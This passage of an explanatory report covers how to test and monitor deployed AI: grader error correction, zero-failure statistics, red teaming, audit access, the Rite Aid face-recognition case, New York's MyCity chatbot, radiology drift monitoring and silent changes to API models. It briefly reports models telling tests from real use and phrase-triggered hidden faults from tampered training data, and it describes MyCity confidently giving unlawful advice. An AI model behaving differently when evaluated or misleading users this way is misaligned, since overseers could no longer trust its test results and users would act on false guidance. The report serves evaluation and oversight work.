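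These two measures can also correct the grader's results on a larger set of answers:

True failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 5% of 2,000 new answers, the corrected failure rate is about 2.2%, and most of the flags are false alarms. The correction assumes that the grader is as accurate on the new answers as it was on the sample used to test it. The corrected rate is also uncertain because, with 30 unsafe answers in that sample, the grader's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

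Leigh Bates of the accountancy firm PwC writes in the AI Verify Foundation's report that a grader from the same model family as the application might give biased marks, although PwC had not seen this happen. Using a grader from another family is a sensible precaution, but its marks can still be wrong. When Fox and colleagues audited AI scribes, one model family flagged about twice as many notes as another under identical instructions. An organisation can only tell which of two such graders to believe by comparing their marks with those of human reviewers.

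### Fixing the faults

Once testers have reported the failures, the deployer can usually change the application's instructions, its documents and perhaps its filters, but only the builder can retrain the model. Singapore AISI advises organisations to decide which failures are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and to keep fixing and retesting until those are gone. For other failures, the organisation can compare how often the application fails with how often its previous version or human staff do. A chatbot that gives wrong directions in 2% of conversations may be acceptable if staff at the information desk do so in 3%.

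Retesting also needs repeated runs. If a question failed in one run out of five before the fix, a single good answer afterwards is very little evidence that the fix worked, because the chance of a good answer was already 80%. Testers need 14 good answers in a row before the chance of getting them without any real improvement falls below 5%.

The deployer also has to rerun the rest of the test set, since a fix can cause new problems. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing overdoses might also stop it from telling a parent the correct dose. It is best to withhold some test cases from whoever makes the fix, who might otherwise correct the answers to the test questions without correcting the general fault. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is "performative" if nobody tracks the problems and verifies the fixes. The deployer should repeat the test later, in case the builder has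 changed the model.

### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose the retest produces no failures at all in 300 trials. It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot is safe, but a chatbot with a low failure rate would often produce the same result. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a chatbot's failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the chance is even smaller at higher rates. So at 95% confidence, the result rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not rates below that. In 100,000 conversations, the chatbot could still fail anywhere from zero to about 1,000 times.

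A handy approximation is that the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures that would mean in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

IMDA's suggested minimum of 30 prompts for a narrow topic is enough to find common faults but gives almost no evidence about rare ones. The few hundred cases that most pilot testers used could at best rule out failure rates above about 1%. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after 300 straight passes.

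Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts. A guest article in the pilot report by Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrongly puts the number at roughly 10,000, and IMDA repeats the mistake in its guide. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure even once is only 63%. The correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin's broader point that testing huge numbers of prompts blindly is impractical.

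The trials also have to be independent, and repeats of the same question are not. Suppose a chatbot always fails on 5% of the questions that users ask and never fails on the others. A tester who picks 30 questions at random and asks each ten times gets 300 answers, but has a 21% chance of having picked none of the questions that fail. With 300 different questions picked at random, that chance would be about one in five million. Repeating questions is still useful for finding faults that appear only some of the time.

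### Why attacks don't give a failure rate

Even a large test measures the failure rate only for conversations like the ones in the test. Red teamers deliberately hold conversations unlike ordinary ones, and they may adapt each attempt to the chatbot's last answer. PRISM Eval used an automated tool that adapted its attempts like this when it tested Changi Airport's chatbot for six kinds of harmful content. A tool that keeps trying until the chatbot fails can show how hard it is to cause a failure, but its success rate depends on how many attempts it makes.

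To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, a deployer has to weight each kind of conversation by how common it is. In this invented example, testers ran the same number of trials for each of three kinds:

| Kind of conversation | Failure rate in the test | Number among 100,000 real conversations | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 0.2% | 95,000 | 190 |
| Confused or incomplete questions | 5% | 4,900 | 245 |
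| Deliberate attacks | 30% | 100 | 30 |

The failure rate across the whole test is nearly 12%, but the rate in real use is under 0.5%. More than nine in ten of the real failures involve no attack, so a team that worked only on resisting attacks would leave most of them unfixed. But if attackers share a method that works, the 100 attacks might soon become 10,000. One successful attack may also do far more damage than a routine mistake, for instance by exposing other customers' records.

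Ordinary questions are worth testing as well as adversarial ones. In late 2024, IMDA ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, with participants from nine Asian countries. IMDA reports that cultural bias was not uncommon in the models' answers to both everyday and adversarial prompts. Gender bias was the most common kind, mostly in situations involving women and caregiving.

A deployer that already has users can draw a random sample of real conversations, remove personal details and have experts grade the answers, rather than guess what mix of questions users ask. For a new product, a limited launch to a small group of users could provide the first sample.

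### Whether outside access is enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can't examine an AI system properly. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors can easily miss a dangerous one. With access to the model's internals, they could search for failures more effectively, study how the model produces its answers, and retrain it slightly to look for abilities that don't show in its usual behaviour. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the builder's documentation, training data and test results, which would help them decide where to look.

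Brundage and colleagues make a similar case about the companies that build the most advanced models. They call assessments based on public information and products "valuable but insufficient", because outsiders often can't tell under what conditions a company ran a test or whether it withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance, each giving auditors more access than the last. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say neither of the top two is feasible yet.

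A deployer could reply that its question is much narrower. A clinic needs to know how often its chatbot gives its own patients bad advice, not everything the underlying model could do in anyone's hands. There is no established way to calculate that rate from the model's weights, and the builder doesn't know the clinic's patients. The clinic can estimate it directly by having its doctors mark a random sample of its conversations. This reply seems right for failures that happen in one conversation in 50, where white-box access would add little except an explanation.

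The reply is much weaker for rare failures. If a chatbot gives lethal advice once in 100,000 conversations, no sample small enough for a clinic to grade is likely to include it. Sampling is also likely to miss a fault that appears only after a particular phrase, whether the fault arose by accident or because somebody tampered with the training data. Someone with access to the model or its training records might find such a fault, though Casper and colleagues' argument doesn't show that they would. Using the chatbot for a narrow purpose doesn't protect the clinic, because patients can still trigger faults unrelated to that purpose.

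It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, according to the AI Safety Report, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, quoted in *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. That is another reason to keep grading samples of real conversations after launch. A clinic depends on the builder or an auditor with deeper access to find rare and hidden failures. Before signing a contract, it can at least ask who has looked for these failures, what access they had, and what they found.

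## Faults found by outsiders: Rite Aid and New York City's business chatbot

A deployer that doesn't test its system may learn about its faults from outsiders. A US regulator exposed false matches by the face recognition system that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used in its stores. Journalists found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was advising people to break the law.

### Face recognition in Rite Aid's stores

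In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, filed a complaint against Rite Aid together with a proposed settlement. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. In a statement quoted in Levy's *Rite Aid reaches settlement with FTC over use of facial recognition*, the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and described its facial recognition programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The account below is therefore the FTC's. Much of it draws on records kept by Rite Aid and its staff, so the counts of alerts are harder to dispute than the claim that the company's precautions were unreasonable.

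According to the FTC (2023), Rite Aid bought its facial recognition technology from two vendors, one after the other. It built a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest", including people it suspected of crimes in its stores. Cameras captured shoppers' faces, and the software compared them with the photos in the database. If the match score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, an employee received an alert by phone.

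The alert usually contained both photos and an instruction, but not the score, so a marginal match looked the same as a strong one. The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct.

Staff recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020. In one case, they called the police and asked a Black woman to leave because of an alert for someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

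Many other alerts were implausible because of where they occurred. One photo set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. More than 2,000 alerts came so close in time to another alert for the same person in a distant place that they could not all be right. If the same photo matches shoppers in Philadelphia and Los Angeles an hour apart, at least one match must be false, whoever the shoppers are. Rite Aid could have found these conflicts by sorting its alerts by photo, time and store.

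The company could also have limited the use of each photo to stores near the one that added it. More than 5,000 alerts occurred over 100 miles from the store that had added the photo. This limit would have missed some travelling thieves, but most of the distant comparisons probably just gave the software more chances to pick out an innocent lookalike.

### The checks the FTC said were missing

The FTC's complaint alleges failures at every stage, from the purchase to the handling of individual alerts:

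- Rite Aid did not assess the risks to customers. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme named only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".
- It did not ask the first vendor about accuracy tests or obtain any results from the second. It ran a pilot in a few stores before expanding, but did not measure the rate of false matches.
- It never checked whether errors varied by race or sex, as the British police's test later did.
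- It had rules for photo quality but did not enforce them. Staff added blurry and badly lit pictures, even though the first vendor had warned that an enrolment without a good photo was "not useful".
- It rarely verified that employees had completed their one to two hours of training, which barely mentioned false matches, if at all.
- It did not require staff to confirm a match, for instance by checking identification. Most entries in the database had no name, so employees could not call out the name as instructed.
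- It did not track results. The first system had no way to record them. The second did, but employees left about two thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome.
- It kept using photos that had repeatedly caused false matches.

A photo that a Bronx store added in May 2020 illustrates the last two failures. By July it had caused over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the company's total in that period, and more than 99% of them were in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". Even with incomplete records, Rite Aid could have seen that it should delete the photo.

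### What the order required

A federal judge approved the settlement in February 2024. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. It also set conditions for any later security system that identifies or analyses customers by their physical traits or behaviour, such as their voice or the way they walk. If the FTC's allegations are correct, most of these conditions would have given Rite Aid a warning:

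| Requirement | What Rite Aid could have noticed |
|---|---|
| Oblige vendors by contract to supply the information needed for a risk assessment | That it had no evidence of accuracy |
| Test the system before use and at least yearly, in realistic conditions, and check results against other evidence such as identity documents | The rate of false matches, before staff confronted any customers |
| Compare error rates by race, sex, age and disability | Groups with more false matches |
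| Record whether each result was wrong and what staff did about it | The share of alerts that were wrong at each store |
| Review staff's actions at least yearly | Employees telling people to leave when the instruction was only to observe them |
| Review the equipment at least yearly | Cameras that took poor pictures at night |
| Review the stored photos at least monthly and remove any with two or more known errors | The Bronx photo, after its second recorded "Bad Match" |
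| Notify people of actions that could harm them, and investigate every complaint | False matches that employees had believed |

The last requirement matters because an employee who believes a false match won't report it as one. The customer knows the match is wrong, but Rite Aid did not tell customers it used the technology and instructed employees not to reveal it. Under the order, the company would have had to acknowledge a complaint within seven days and send its conclusions within another 30.

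The order also required Rite Aid to stop using a system under certain conditions, such as a lack of reliable scientific evidence that its results were likely to be accurate, or a risk of substantial harm from errors that the company could not promptly eliminate. New York's hiring law doesn't require companies to stop using a system on such grounds.

### Unlawful advice from a city website

New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation deployed the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer questions from business owners. The office was also partly the builder, because it used Microsoft's AI service and added information from more than 2,000 of the city's own web pages. The city promised "actionable and trusted information", according to *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024).

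In March 2024, about six months after the launch, The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, tested the chatbot with questions a business owner might ask. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal* (2024) describes some of the answers. The chatbot said that businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of these are illegal in New York, apart from rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to state the minimum wage correctly.

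Others soon found more mistakes. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, asked whether shops had to display the full price including any credit card surcharge. The chatbot said no, although a law that took effect that February required it. The chatbot may have been relying on outdated material. If so, asking it about each new law would have been an easy test.

Under the OECD's definitions, a wrong answer is a hazard until somebody acts on it. The OECD's *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024), an entry in its public incident monitor, describes the legal violations and harm as potential. If a landlord had rejected a tenant because of the chatbot's advice, the city would probably never have found out, since neither the landlord nor the tenant would have had much reason to report the chatbot.

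### Twenty-two months online

Mayor Eric Adams said that staff would use The Markup's article to fix the problems, but he kept the chatbot online. The city changed the warning on its page to call the chatbot "a beta product" and to tell users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, and the chatbot answered yes.

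A lawyer who represents tenants had asked the chatbot whether tenants can withhold rent if a landlord doesn't make repairs, and had received a firm no. The Markup's journalists also asked this question, twice in the same words, and got two very different answers. The city may have been changing the chatbot at the time, so this does not prove that it was inherently inconsistent, but later tests found the same problem.

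The New York City Comptroller's office ran those tests. It is separate from the office of the state Comptroller, who audited enforcement of the hiring law. According to the city Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* (2025), the chatbot first said it had no information about where a restaurant can put its trash, then gave a detailed answer to the identical question. It answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

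The technology office replied that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. But it had divided by the number of questions in its records, which was lower than the number users had asked. The auditors divided by all the questions and got weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Their method is harsh, because it counts every unrecorded question as a failure. The office's rate is right only if the chatbot did equally well on the unrecorded questions, which is also doubtful. The office's weekly report for August listed no inconsistent answers, although the auditors had easily found some. A reviewer who reads each answer once can't spot inconsistency unless users happen to repeat a question.

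The auditors recommended red teaming. The office said it already did this and rejected the recommendation, along with the other six in the audit. Its evidence of red teaming was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, and the summary did not make clear whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

The chatbot stayed online until the city had a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with a budget gap to close. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the outlet's reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, over 22 months after the first article.

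### Who could see the evidence

Rite Aid had nearly all the evidence about its false matches. A customer whom staff wrongly asked to leave might not know that software was involved, let alone that the same photo had set off alerts in 130 stores. An outsider needed the company's records to discover the pattern. By the FTC's account, Rite Aid quickly became aware of false matches but failed to count them and act on them. The FTC's complaint came more than three years after the last alert it describes.

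Anyone could test the New York chatbot and check its answers against the law. The journalists had only black-box access, while the city also had the logs and controlled the source documents. The journalists found the faults because they asked questions whose correct answers they could establish. City lawyers could have done the same before the launch. If the chatbot had got just one in ten common legal questions wrong, a test of 30 different questions would have had a 96% chance of catching at least one error.

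Public evidence was easier to find, but the outsiders who found it couldn't necessarily require changes. The FTC obtained a binding order against Rite Aid, while in the case of New York City's chatbot, The Markup and the City Comptroller could only publish findings and make recommendations, respectively.

### Disclaimers and feedback instead of testing

After the first reports, a spokesperson for New York's technology office defended the chatbot to Engadget (2024), saying that the site told users to check answers against the links provided and that its feedback option would help improve the tool. Both points have some merit, since real users ask questions that no tester would think of, and a user who follows the link may find the correct rule. The Markup later reported that the city had improved some answers but also seemed to have limited which questions the chatbot would answer.

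But a disclaimer leaves users to find the faults themselves, and a shop owner who has to read the regulations anyway gains little from the chatbot. The warning also conflicted with the city's promise of trusted information. No more than a few weeks before The Markup's first article, the city's small business commissioner had told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust". He mentioned a lawsuit over wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot and said this "can't happen to government".

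Rite Aid's vendors gave disclaimers too. The first refused in its contract to guarantee accuracy or take responsibility for misidentification. The second described each alert as a "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion. Such disclaimers may protect a vendor, but they also give the buyer a good reason to run its own tests. They did little to help an employee who had no score, no name to check and almost no training in comparing faces.

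User feedback is more useful than a disclaimer because it can be counted, but the count is easy to misread. In July and August 2025, users asked the New York chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors put it at 71% of ratings, but annoyed users may be more likely to leave one. Neither figure is an error rate, because users can't always recognise a wrong answer. People who ask whether they may refuse cash usually don't know the answer, so they are more likely to complain about a refusal to answer than about a confident wrong answer.

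The chatbot received about 35 questions a day, so the city could have had people who knew the rules check every answer. Rite Aid had too many alerts to check them all, more than 20,000 in less than three months of 2020 if the figure for the Bronx photo's share of alerts is right. But it could have followed up a random sample, and it already had thousands of reports of false matches from its employees.

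## Monitoring radiology software without knowing the right answer

Someone who knew New York's business rules could have checked the MyCity chatbot's answers on the day it gave them, and the sepsis audits could take the right answers from patients' records. Radiology software is harder to check because it analyses a scan within minutes, but the confirmed diagnosis may come years later or never. If the software finds nothing on a chest X-ray and the radiologist agrees, nobody orders the biopsy that could show that they were both wrong.

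Breast screening shows how much the delay in learning the right answer matters. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's AI on the mammograms of 115,973 British women, using 39 months of follow-up to establish who had cancer. Of the 2,001 cancers they counted, the original screening had found only 876. The rest were found before or at the next screening. The AI's sensitivity was 91% for the cancers found at the original screening, but 54% for all of them. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the first scan, so missing them was not necessarily a mistake. But a hospital judging the software in its first few months could calculate only a figure like the 91%.

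### Three kinds of drift

Until the diagnoses arrive, a hospital can look for signs that something has changed. Drift can occur in three places:

- Input drift is a change in the scans or the patients, for instance after the hospital replaces a scanner.
- Output drift is a change in the software's results, such as the share of scans it flags.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between the two, so that the same scan now calls for a different answer. This would happen if radiologists began to recommend follow-up for smaller lung nodules than before.

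Concept drift is the hardest to notice. If neither the software nor the mix of scans changes, the outputs won't change either, even though more of them are now wrong. Input drift is easier to measure but may be harmless, since many changes in a scan's appearance don't affect the result.

Accuracy does decline in practice. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration. Over time, the model's false positives increased and the share of its alerts that were correct fell.

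### The FAMOS simulation

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system for monitoring radiology tools on two commercial products that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays, at two large National Health Service (NHS) sites in Britain. FAMOS uses the scans, the tools' results and clinicians' responses to them, so it doesn't need access to either model's internals. Patient data stay at each site, and only summary figures leave it.

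The study was a simulation in which the researchers ran stored X-rays through the tools as if they had just arrived, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. No patient's care depended on the results. The researchers did not plant any faults, so the study can show that the system runs and raises alerts, but not what share of real faults it would catch. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

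FAMOS's first signal is the appearance of the scans. An image model from Microsoft turns each X-ray into a long list of numbers, which a statistical method condenses into 27 uncorrelated features. FAMOS then measures how unusual the scan is:

T² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₇²

Each *z* is the scan's distance from the average on one feature, in standard deviations. An average scan scores about 27, and FAMOS flagged the 78 scans that scored above 53.3. Luis and colleagues attribute 90% of these to real problems with the image, mainly poor positioning, although their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78 scans (85%). Some of the problems were implants and other medical devices, which a better X-ray would not remove.

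The number of flagged scans means little by itself, because the threshold came from the same scans. It was set slightly above the score that 90% of scans fell below, so nearly 10% were bound to exceed it, however good the images were. In practice, a hospital could set the threshold using scans from a period it trusts, then watch whether a larger share of later scans exceeds it.

The second signal is how often a tool reports each abnormality. The researchers used baseline scans to estimate how likely the tool was to report each one, given the patient's age and sex. A chart then keeps a running total of the evidence that the odds of a report have doubled or halved. To set the alert limits, the researchers simulated 5,000 runs with no real change and chose a limit that about 5% of them crossed.

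Four charts crossed their limits. One product reported more of a certain type of lung opacity than expected, and fewer cases of two changes to the aorta. The other reported more masses than expected in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, so an update cannot have caused the alerts. But all four could be due to chance, because the researchers did not adjust for the number of charts. If the two products reported a total of 40 abnormalities, there would be 80 charts, and about four would cross their limits without any real change.

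The third signal is agreement between clinicians and the tool. At each site, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. They accepted a result only if they agreed with everything the tool had reported. At the first site, agreement began at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second, it rose from about 70% to about 83%, according to a statistical model of the readers' decisions, but no individual reader's chart crossed its alert limit. Whether FAMOS detected a change at the second site therefore depends on which of the two methods is used.

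The input and output results come only from the first site because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data too late. A hospital investigating a patient's complaint could easily run into the same problem.

### From 8% to 12%

Suppose that a tool normally flags 8% of a hospital's chest X-rays for a possible lung nodule, and that this month it flagged 12%. The first thing to rule out is chance. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a week would see 12 or more flags in about one week in ten even if nothing had changed. If the hospital took 2,000 X-rays in the month, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and a reviewer has to separate at least four others:

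| Explanation | What the reviewer would expect to see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Little change among patients of the same age and from the same source | Compare rates within each group |
| A new scanner | A rise only in scans from that machine | Compare scanners, using similar patients |
| A software update | A sudden rise on one date, often across all scanners and groups | Ask the vendor for the update history and run stored scans through both versions |
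| A real rise in disease | More confirmed cases as well as more flags | Compare with follow-up scans, biopsies and other hospitals |

A change in the mix of patients can account for the entire rise in the share of scans flagged, even if the tool works as before. If it flags 20% of inpatient scans and 4% of outpatient scans, and inpatients go from a quarter of all scans to half, the overall rate rises from 8% to 12%.

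A new scanner could also raise the share of scans that the tool flags. If the tool flags 8% of scans from the old machines and 16% from the new one, and half of all scans come from the new one, the overall rate rises from 8% to 12%. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's AI recommended recalling 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer scanner and 6.3% of those whose mammograms came from an older model by the same manufacturer.

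Vendors also regularly update commercial AI for mammograms, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* points out. The scanner's own software may change too. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports that some models still performed well on ultrasound images after such an update, while others did not. A reviewer who asks only the AI vendor about updates could miss a change to the scanner's software.

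Several of these may happen at once, for instance if a hospital opens a new clinic with its own scanner. To help tell them apart, radiologists can read 100 randomly chosen flagged scans without seeing the tool's result. At three minutes each, this would take five hours and give the share of correct flags to within about ten percentage points. If that share has dropped sharply, a real rise in disease is unlikely to be the main explanation.

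Charts like those in FAMOS would be slow to pick up this particular rise. With an expected rate *p*, each scan changes the running total by:

- ln(2 ÷ (1 + *p*)) if the tool flags it
- ln(1 ÷ (1 + *p*)) if it does not

When *p* is 8%, a flagged scan adds 0.616 to the total and an unflagged one subtracts 0.077. If the true rate is still 8%, the total tends to fall. If the odds of a flag have doubled, making the rate 14.8%, the total rises by an average of 0.026 per scan. At a rate of 12%, it rises by an average of only 0.006. A hospital can design the chart to detect smaller changes, but the chart will then raise more false alarms or take longer to detect a change.

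Kelly and colleagues dealt with a similar rise when they ran Google's AI silently at two London screening services. The AI recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had chosen the original threshold using data from 2016, seven years before the trial. The AI still ranked suspicious scans above normal ones about as well as before, so a new threshold was a reasonable fix. But the recall rates varied a lot from week to week, which would have made a smaller shift much harder to notice.

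### When clinicians agree more often

Rising agreement sounds like good news, but it can also mean that clinicians have stopped checking the tool's results. In this invented example, agreement on 100 scans rises from 80% to 90% for three different reasons:

| | Tool's errors | Errors clinicians reject | Correct results clinicians reject | Agreement | Errors clinicians accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
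| Before | 10 | 8 | 12 | 80% | 2 |
| The tool improves | 4 | 3 | 7 | 90% | 1 |
| Clinicians learn when to trust it | 10 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 2 |
| Clinicians defer to it | 10 | 3 | 7 | 90% | 7 |

A hospital that tracks only agreement can't distinguish the last row from the other two, even though clinicians in the last row accept more than three times as many errors as before.

The tools in FAMOS did not change, so improvements to them can't explain the rise at the second site. The readers there were senior trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical work and on-call shifts, while most readers at the first site were experienced reporting radiographers with dedicated time. Tired or hurried readers may well defer to the tools more, but Luis and colleagues rightly call the rise a reason to investigate and not proof of deference. Nobody graded how difficult the later cases were, so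 they may also have been easier.

A hospital could check whether clinicians defer to the tool by asking them to record their own opinion of some scans before they see its result. It could also mix in stored scans with a known diagnosis that the tool gets wrong, and count how many of the errors clinicians accept. The hospital would mark these scans clearly in the system so that they don't enter a patient's record.

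Feedback buttons are a poor substitute for knowing the right answer. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the US and Europe. One said that only some users click the buttons, and that they tend to do so when the AI makes an error. Another pointed out that hospitals buy AI partly to save radiologists' time, and clicking a button for every scan uses up some of that time.

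If the software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital loses this signal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should then report a random selection of the X-rays the AI classified as normal.

### Who monitors, and who is responsible

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief on an American Hospital Association survey, reports that 79% of US hospitals with predictive AI monitored at least some of their models after launch in 2024, including 58% that monitored all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey and gives the frequently quoted figure that 58.1% of these hospitals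 monitored their predictive AI, which counts only those that monitored all or most of their models.

These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor models continuously. The survey asked what share of models the hospital had evaluated with its own data, and one of the options was "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital that checked a model once after launch could give the same answer as one that checks every week. The hospitals also reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited responded. Among independent hospitals, 38% monitored all or most of their models, compared with 62% of hospitals in a larger system.

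The survey covered predictive models linked to patient records, not radiology tools specifically. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Of these, 73% got it only from sources other than their records vendor, so any monitoring by that vendor may not cover it.

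Interviews suggest that monitoring is weaker than the survey indicates. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all knew that models can deteriorate, but none described a well-established monitoring programme, and most of the failures they recalled were discovered by chance. One expert had worked at an institution where a laboratory system, not necessarily an AI one, produced wrong results for six months. Only a researcher who thought the data made no sense noticed the problem.

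The experts also disagreed about whose job monitoring was. A machine learning researcher thought it was someone else's job, perhaps the IT department's, but added that IT staff were already overwhelmed by old software. A legal expert said that relying on the doctor to catch every error was like taking every player in a football team off the field except the goalkeeper.

Owens and colleagues suspect that some of this ignorance is strategic, because an institution may escape liability for harm it never knew about. Their interviews more directly support a simpler explanation, that hospitals fear being "left behind" and spend their effort on launching new tools. They interviewed 21 people, many recruited through personal contacts, so the study can't show how common either motive is.

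One interviewee proposed copying the rules for American hospital laboratories. Each laboratory must validate a test locally, even if the national regulator has approved it, and must appoint a director who is responsible for its quality. A similar rule for AI would at least establish who has to review the alerts.

### What monitoring costs and what it catches

The main burden of monitoring is staff time, and false alarms add to it. Of the 16 radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed, 10 were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early trials. The group's most common method was comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, which is slow. One radiologist did this work unpaid, and another said the vendor had offered no advice on monitoring.

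There is much less evidence about the benefits. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for research on how medical AI performs after development and found only 18 suitable studies, few of which monitored a system in live use. FAMOS did not measure costs or test whether anyone could correct a problem after an alert. It is therefore too early to say that a system like FAMOS prevents enough harm to justify its cost.

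The argument for simpler checks is stronger. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors the 17 radiology algorithms it built and runs. A weekly email lists how many scans each algorithm has processed. For two of them, the number fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the label on a type of scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the hospital's technical systems had the same effect.

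Another Mayo algorithm outlines arteries, and specialists then correct the outlines. When it failed and they had to start from scratch, the median time per case rose from 19 minutes to 44. At that rate, a fault affecting 100 cases would add about 40 hours of work, far more time than it takes to read a weekly email.

A hospital cannot tell from counts alone that a tool is processing every scan but getting more of them wrong. To detect this, it needs independent readings of some scans, and it makes sense to spend more on these where a missed finding would be dangerous, as with a stroke. A small hospital with one purchased tool could start by counting the scans the tool processes and flags each week, broken down by scanner, and keep the figures for much longer than 30 days.

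## Detecting changes in a language model reached through an API

A hospital can at least ask when its radiology vendor last sent an update. Many other organisations use a language model that runs entirely on someone else's computers, and they reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another over the internet. The deployer's software sends a request with the model's name, some settings and a prompt, and gets text back. The name can stay the same for months while the system behind it changes, for several reasons:

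- New version: the company redirects the name to a different model.
- Settings: it changes the model's standing instructions, or how long the model reasons before it answers.
- Compression: it stores the model's weights less precisely (quantization), which is cheaper but can make the answers worse.
- Routing: it sends some requests to different servers, or to a cheaper model.
- Fault: the software or hardware that runs the model goes wrong.

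Version pinning protects against some of these changes. The deployer requests a specific version, and the provider signals that this version will stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that users have no practical way to verify that it does. Even a provider that keeps the model fixed may change other things that affect its answers, such as the software that runs it. Anthropic has said, according to Willison in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, that it doesn't alter a model's weights without changing the version number, but the software running its models malfunctioned in 2025.

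### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults degraded some answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the details:

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters and errors appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for Opus, to 2 September for Sonnet | Not published |
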